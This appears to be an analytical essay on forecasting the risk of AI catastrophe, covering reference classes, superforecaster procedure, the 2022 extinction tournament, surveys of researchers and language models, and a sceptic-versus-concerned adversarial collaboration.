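Similarity weights allow a less drastic response, but the formula divides by the total similarity, so cutting every class's similarity to a tenth would leave the prior unchanged. A forecaster who thinks all the classes are poor guides should therefore give some weight to a default prior that doesn't depend on any of them. Otherwise, the least bad class can get a large weight just because the others are worse.

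Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name the specific method they mean. He observed that people use the term for reference classes, but also for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, drawing loose analogies and distrusting strange claims. Evidence that one of these methods works can then lead people to trust the others without justification.

His advice applies to similarity weighting too. Flyvbjerg's uplifts count all past projects in a class equally, so their success in forecasting transport budgets isn't evidence that anyone can choose good feature weights for AI.

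## How superforecasters blend base rates and adjust them

Superforecasters are generalists with accurate records on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election. They usually start from base rates, adjust for the details of the case and average the result with other people's forecasts. They choose reference classes about as informally as anyone else, but they can check their accuracy on questions with known answers.

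### The procedure

The advice grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. It has four steps:

1. Find several reference classes for the event and look up the rate in each.
2. Combine the rates, with more weight on the classes that fit better.
3. Adjust the result for evidence about the particular case.
4. Average it with other people's forecasts.

Suppose Mina wants to know the chance that a president will lose office within a year. Each year, 8% of presidents in the region lose office, as do 12% of presidents in a second term and 22% of those facing a recession. Mina weights the three rates equally and starts at 14%. The finance minister then resigns, which she considers twice as likely if the president will lose office within the year than if not. This doubles the odds from 14:86 to 28:86 and raises her forecast to about 25%. Four colleagues forecast 12%, 15%,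 18% and 30%, so the median of the five forecasts is 18%.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) illustrates the second and third steps with a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. Online reviews provide one outside view, a friend's opinion another, and the visitor's usual taste for Asian food a third. The visitor weights them by how reliably each predicts a good meal and picks a Thai restaurant. Then someone offers the visitor a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the three outside views accounts for this, so the visitor should adjust the forecast using what they know about the molecule.

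Muehlhauser thinks outside views work best when past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, and inside views work best when the forecaster understands the causes well and few similar cases exist. His example is the speed of single computer processors, which had risen for decades before the trend broke down around 2004. A forecaster extrapolating the trend would have missed the change, but one who understood heat and power consumption might have predicted it.

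Commenters suspected hindsight, and a researcher looked into it for Muehlhauser. The semiconductor industry's roadmaps had identified the physical obstacles well in advance and accurately predicted when they would arise. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stall, and roadmaps as late as 2005 still projected much faster chips. This suggests that even people who know the relevant causes can fail to adjust their forecasts enough.

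### Choosing among many outside views

In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim shows how hard the first step can be. Tesla's shares cost $1,800 when he wrote. For 90% of the previous year they had cost between $200 and $1,000, so that year was a poor guide to the price six months later. Companies with similar price-to-earnings ratios, or whose shares had also risen ninefold in a year, were no better guides. Manheim would instead look at option prices, which show how much traders expect the share price to move.

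To estimate Kim Jong-un's chances of staying alive, a forecaster could start with North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or with Kim's family, including a brother who died at 46 and a grandfather who lived to 82. The closest reference class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

Manheim expects Robin Hanson to compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky to compare it with the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. A dozen AI researchers would suggest at least a dozen more reference classes. Manheim concludes that every reference class comes from some model of the world, and recommends consulting several. One reader offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to choose between them by the end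 of the following year.

Another reader suggested looking for better weights. Manheim replied that a useful causal model matters more. If forecasters treat share prices as a random walk, they need a reference class only for how much prices fluctuate, and which class they choose matters much less. He recalls using the forecasts implied by options prices and easily beating superforecasters who built their own models of asset prices. Nobody has a model of AI catastrophe that makes the choice of class matter so little.

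A poorly chosen reference class can also make a reasonable adjustment look extreme. A commenter described a dispute over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then 58 and in jail awaiting trial, would live until January 2021. One forecaster started from the 0.3% death rate for American women her age and objected that a 10% chance of death was implausibly far from it. Moving from 0.3% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 37. The commenter answered that natural death was not the main danger, so the death rate was a poor starting point. When the evidence seems to require such a large adjustment, a forecaster should check whether another class fits better.

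### The record on short-range questions

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg. Karger says that Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project showed that ordinary people could match, and perhaps beat, experts in some fields. But most research on forecasting methods concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%.

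The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, whose score was equivalent to the 3rd percentile of participants.

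However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the first rule, but there was no sign that it beat the second. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both rules are outside views, so these results support averaging forecasts more than adjusting them for the details of the case.

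Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. It is also uncertain how far superforecasters' success on ordinary questions extends to estimating the risk of extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

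The 2022 tournament tried to extend the method to AI catastrophe. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the two figures are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

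The institute could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer predictions earned higher scores. The hope is that people trying to guess a well-informed group's answer will look for the truth, because they expect the others to do the same.

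The table gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
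| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 survivors.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts (only five people). Hadshar suggests giving these forecasts more weight if reciprocal scores predict accuracy on long-range questions. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting a mistake that the group shares.

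The discussions changed few minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear of the outcome embarrassing them soon.

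As a result, the two groups mostly skipped the fourth step of the procedure, which is to average with people who disagree. An equal-weight average of their median extinction forecasts would have been 1.7% with linear pooling or 1.1% with geometric pooling.

### Base rates in the written rationales

Experts and superforecasters both used historical data where good data existed. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander estimates that past plagues imply about a 20% chance of another major natural plague by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, which he considers reasonable given better medicine. In odds, the experts' forecast was about a third of the historical rate and the superforecasters' was a sixth. People can therefore agree on a base rate and still differ by a factor of two after adjusting it.

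The groups agreed even more closely about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Both put the probability at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every risk.

In the rationales about AI that Hadshar quotes, forecasters mostly use past records as arguments, without turning them into starting probabilities. One team cited the base rate to argue that killing even 10% of humanity was very unlikely. Others pointed to failed predictions of human-level AI, such as Ray Kurzweil's. McCluskey met sceptics who recalled that the internet had affected economic growth less than people had predicted.

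More worried participants pointed instead to decades of growth in computing power and to AI's record of often progressing faster than experts predicted. One team cited an earlier forecasting contest in which people underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. According to another rationale, people tend to underestimate defences when there is no base rate.

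Other people's estimates provided another starting point. A commenter on Hadshar's summary found seven earlier forecasts in the background material on AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that experts had stayed close to that number. One participant thought many people had anchored on Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. If several forecasters start from the same published estimate, averaging their forecasts counts that estimate several times.

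The superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 is nearly 90 times the rate they gave for causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so they did not simply apply that rate to AI. A linear average would produce 0.38% with about 0.75% of the weight on a class where half of all cases end in extinction and the rest on a class with the lower rate. The experts' 3% would require about 6% of the weight on the first class. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and both forecasts also account for the chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive by 2100.

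### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
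| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so their better forecasts for AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

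### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year,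 but they had $100 billion by July.

The largest forecasting error was about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

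Part of Todd's explanation is a reference-class problem. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends, and progress then followed the new one. Giving a probability for each trend would have made the uncertainty clearer.

The errors weren't all in the same direction. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

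### What a poor record on speed implies about risk

Ignoring any danger from weaker systems, the chance of extinction by 2100 has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(extinction if it arrives)

The misses mostly concern the chance that human-level AI arrives, which superforecasters had already put high. Judging from their answers, Alexander guesses that they gave it about an 80% chance by 2100. If so, their 0.38% total implies a risk of about 0.48% once human-level AI arrives, and becoming certain of its arrival would raise the total only to that figure. Even when the institute later asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median risk estimate was 1%, a third of the experts' original figure.

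Faster progress could also raise the second part, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. It might mean AI becomes more powerful than sceptics expect. McCluskey guessed that about half the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful it would become.

The misses also weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Anyone who lowered their estimate because predictions about AI had usually overestimated progress should now raise it, since recent predictions have mostly underestimated progress. Other arguments for a low estimate, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, don't depend on that record.

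The ratio of the two groups' probabilities for each AI result measures how strongly that result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly. Counting them as a single result, by taking the geometric mean of the ratios, gives about 2.8 to 1. Starting from equal trust in the two groups, this raises the weight on the experts to 74%. Applying the same weights to the groups' median forecasts of extinction would raise their linear average from 1.7% to 2.3%.

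Even that increase depends on assuming that people who predict AI progress better also predict extinction better, and the tournament offers little support for this. Across the 38 questions, participants' accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Karger had expected an unclear result, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-range forecasts. But the 38 questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen and bioweapons, which could make a link between accuracy on AI and views of AI risk harder to see.

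One question in the next group, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one, but people could accept it and still disagree about whether such AI is likely to kill everyone.

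## How far published estimates differ, and what definitions, dates and samples explain

Individuals' published estimates of the danger from AI range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But some people on such lists mean human extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment, and few give a date. One exception is a departing Anthropic safety researcher, who was thinking of the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

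Surveys are easier to compare because everyone in a group answers the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which 272 experts made estimates, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds.

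The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the forecasts of a standing expert panel. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard book talk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models one of the researchers' questions.

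| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 other researchers in the same survey | Same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |
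| Delphi experts, late 2025 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | – | 21.5% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 (before it began) | As for the researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 50% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | As for the researchers | None | 10% | 10.2% |

### Outcome and cause

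The Delphi figure of 21.5% is at least 60 times the probability that the median superforecaster or AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that their Delphi study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required a million deaths or a large enough financial loss alone.

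The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that this will happen by 2031. If the one-in-four figure assumes that the event happens by 2050, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. Otherwise it is 25%. Both are close to the Delphi figure of 21.5%, so most of the apparent gap between the Delphi experts and the forecasters seems to come from the threshold. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million and the Delphi figure covers only one of the study's 24 kinds of risk.

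The same panel put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Asking about this outcome instead lowered the experts' median by a factor of 12 to 62.

The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also count. On the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Applying those shares to the leaders' 25% gives about 17% or 7.5% for AI alone. The leaders probably attribute more of the risk to AI than the panel does, so their figure for AI alone may be higher.

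They also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

### Date and scenario

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI was 150 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grew from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

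Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is within a century, and asked others the same question without a time limit. The limit made little difference. The median was 5% in both groups, and the difference between the means could easily be chance. Researchers may think that a catastrophe will happen within a century if it happens at all, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

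Estimates can depend heavily on the assumed speed of progress, as the 2026 panel shows. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

| AI kills over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
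| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose Carla and Dev both accept the figures for 2100, but Carla is 90% sure that progress will be slow and Dev is 90% sure that it will be rapid. Carla's overall estimate is 2.8% and Dev's is 9.2%, more than three times as high, even though they agree on how dangerous each scenario is.

If each were certain of their own scenario, their estimates would differ by a factor of five, almost as much as superforecasters and AI experts differed on the same outcome in the 2022 tournament. But expectations about the speed of AI progress could explain that whole gap only if the two groups held almost opposite views. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so the 2% already allows for faster progress after that.

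Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The Harvard audience, by contrast, had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

### Wording

Grace and colleagues asked a third group of researchers about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%, both higher than for the general question about AI advances. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. If both groups held the same views, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had found the same pattern. The estimates may be higher because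 describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

In another question, researchers assumed that human-level AI would exist and divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, for which the example was extinction.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates' median answer differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Those asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then gave the chance as "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. Researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown how much less.

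The answer options in a survey can matter as much as the question. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, five of them above 20%. The lowest range, "under 5%", would have covered the median extinction forecasts of both superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament. A respondent with no firm view who picked the middle range would have chosen 40–60%, which was the median answer. The Delphi experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, so an expert who divided it evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe.

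Wording also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which matters for estimates of the risk by a fixed date. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than their median date for human-level machine intelligence.

### Who answers

People who think the risk is tiny seldom spend their careers on it. The lowest answer among the 59 safety leaders was 5%, the same as the median answer among AI researchers.

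Selection could account for most of the gap between the researchers' median of 5% on the general question and the safety leaders' 25%. The middle half of the researchers' answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must be between zero and the median of 5%, so the top must be between 19% and 24%. The top is also the median for the more worried half of the researchers, so surveying only that half would raise the median to about 20%. This doesn't prove that selection explains the gap, since the leaders also answered a different question more than two years later.

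The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who gave the talk. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70% afterwards because the middle person moved up one range. This overstates the overall change, since 61% of them gave the same answer as before and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

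The AI researchers were also a selected group, since only 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject and found no sign of a large bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but this could be because learning about the risk makes people more worried or because worried people read more about it.

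The researchers' figures may also be out of date. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023, but AI has advanced a lot since then. In 2023, about 35% of the researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that researchers have become more worried.

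### Why 241 language models are not 241 judges

Kauk put the general question word for word to language models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers.

Averaging five answers from each model explains only a small part of the difference. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points.

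The models' close agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Language models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and developers then train them further in similar ways. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Under the formula for overlapping estimates, 241 models would count as fewer than ten independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, and as about two if the correlation were 0.5.

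More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk says more capable models might understand their own abilities better, but that the data don't show this. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models', perhaps only because newer models share more training data. For anyone who has already counted the survey of researchers, the models' 10% deserves very little additional weight.

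### The spread that remains

The 1,321 researchers answered the same question at the same time, so differences in date and wording can't explain why their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A single average leaves out most of that variation.

Their mean of 16.2% comes mainly from the higher answers. Half of the researchers said 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half contribute at least 13.7 points, or 85% of it. The top 5% of respondents, who said 70% or more, contribute at least 3.5 points. The median avoids this problem, but it would be 5% whether everyone above it had said 6% or 99%.

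The 2022 tournament is a better test of how much people disagree, because it defined extinction precisely and so avoided differences over what counts as disempowerment. Participants also had the same background material and months to discuss the question. Yet among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero, and some answered exactly zero. Their median of 0.38% doesn't show this spread. The mean would mislead by giving extreme answers too much weight. If one superforecaster had said 50% and the other 87 had said zero, the mean would have been 0.57%.

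The range between the lowest and highest answers exaggerates disagreement, because one unusual answer can widen it greatly. But most of the 29 AI experts' answers were still spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, an almost thousandfold range that is far wider than the gap between the two groups' medians.

Some of the remaining spread may reflect each person's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all questions, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

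## Whether the remaining disagreement comes from defaults or from evidence

Forecasts of the same outcome by the same date can still differ widely. People may start from different default priors, or they may start from similar ones and draw different conclusions from the evidence about AI. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' theorem into a sum that keeps these two sources apart:

log(final odds) = log(default odds) + log(L₁) + log(L₂) + …

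Each L is the likelihood ratio for one piece of evidence, taking the earlier pieces as given. Subtracting one person's sum from another's splits the gap between them in the same way:

gap in final log odds = gap in default log odds + gap in total log likelihood ratios

If two people's final odds differ by a factor of 100 and their default odds differ by a factor of 10, the defaults account for half of the gap in log odds, because log 10 is half of log 100.

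We can't tell from the final forecasts alone how much of the disagreement comes from defaults and how much from evidence. In a 2023 study, two groups gave median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 208. Each row of the table produces these two forecasts, apart from small rounding differences.

| Source of the gap | Low forecaster's default | Low forecaster's likelihood ratio | High forecaster's default | High forecaster's likelihood ratio |
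|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults alone | 0.01% | 12 | 2.0% | 12 |
| Evidence alone | 1% | 0.12 | 1% | 25 |
| Half from each | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.4% | 17 |

To find out which row is right, researchers would have to ask each person for a default, then ask how probable each piece of evidence is if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. They could then check whether the answers multiply out to the person's actual forecast. People who have thought about AI for years may not remember what they believed beforehand, and may pick whatever default produces the forecast they already hold.

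Participants in the 2022 tournament weren't asked for any of this. The 2023 study came closer, because its participants were asked how their forecasts would change if particular events happened.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

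Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They expected this group to give forecasts above 10%.

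Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction, or at least a million years in which the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't count.

The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

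| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians' odds fell from 333 to 208, but little of this came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited the fast-growing response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. One put more weight on AI taking over without causing a catastrophe as defined, and one gave no reason. The sixth revised a base rate, citing a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

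The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 208-fold gap doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' median extinction forecasts for 2100 implied odds that differed by a factor of about eight. Within the sceptic group, the highest final forecast was 20,000 times the lowest.

### What new evidence would change

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk would be if it happened. The likelihood ratio a participant gives an event is the odds they would put on the risk after the event, divided by their current odds.

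The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. If so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about ten, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to 33.

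However, the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair were Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms).

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
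| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of about 22%. The expected reduction in their disagreement is 5.35% in the study but 4.6% when the gaps in the table are weighted directly, probably because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, almost all of the gap would remain, and any narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried after the abilities failed to appear.

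This doesn't show that evidence hardly matters or that the disagreement must come from defaults. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher, so no question could have a large expected effect on a typical sceptic's estimate. The cruxes also concern evidence that was still to come in 2023. The forecasts already reflected whatever people had concluded from earlier evidence, and nobody asked them to separate out its effect.

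The answers do count against the idea that defaults explain everything. If people differed only in their defaults, both groups would multiply their odds by the same factor after any event, but their answers imply different factors. One question asked how participants would revise their forecasts if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecast at all. Some may not have bothered to revise a number that was already tiny, but most sceptics were willing to revise theirs for other events.

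Participants sometimes disagreed even about which direction to update. Ten thought that a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. People from both groups were on each side. Some reasoned that such growth would show AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

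Progress in AI was a weak crux on its own. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median forecast would be 20% among concerned forecasters and 0.12% among sceptics, still more than 200-fold apart in odds. AI has since done far more mathematics than most forecasters expected, but these answers suggest that this should have done little to resolve the disagreement.

### Slow change and the fate of other species

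The two groups described different starting points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that "the world usually changes slowly", which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived. This is the species class, which gives a much higher rate than a history of gradual change.

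The difference in expected speed also appears in the forecasts. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

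The gap shrinks as the outcome becomes broader and the deadline later.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Same as the row above, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

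The concerned group placed nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries, as a default of slow change would lead them to do. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within 1,000 years at 30%, so they don't seem to have started from the view that technology never does serious harm.

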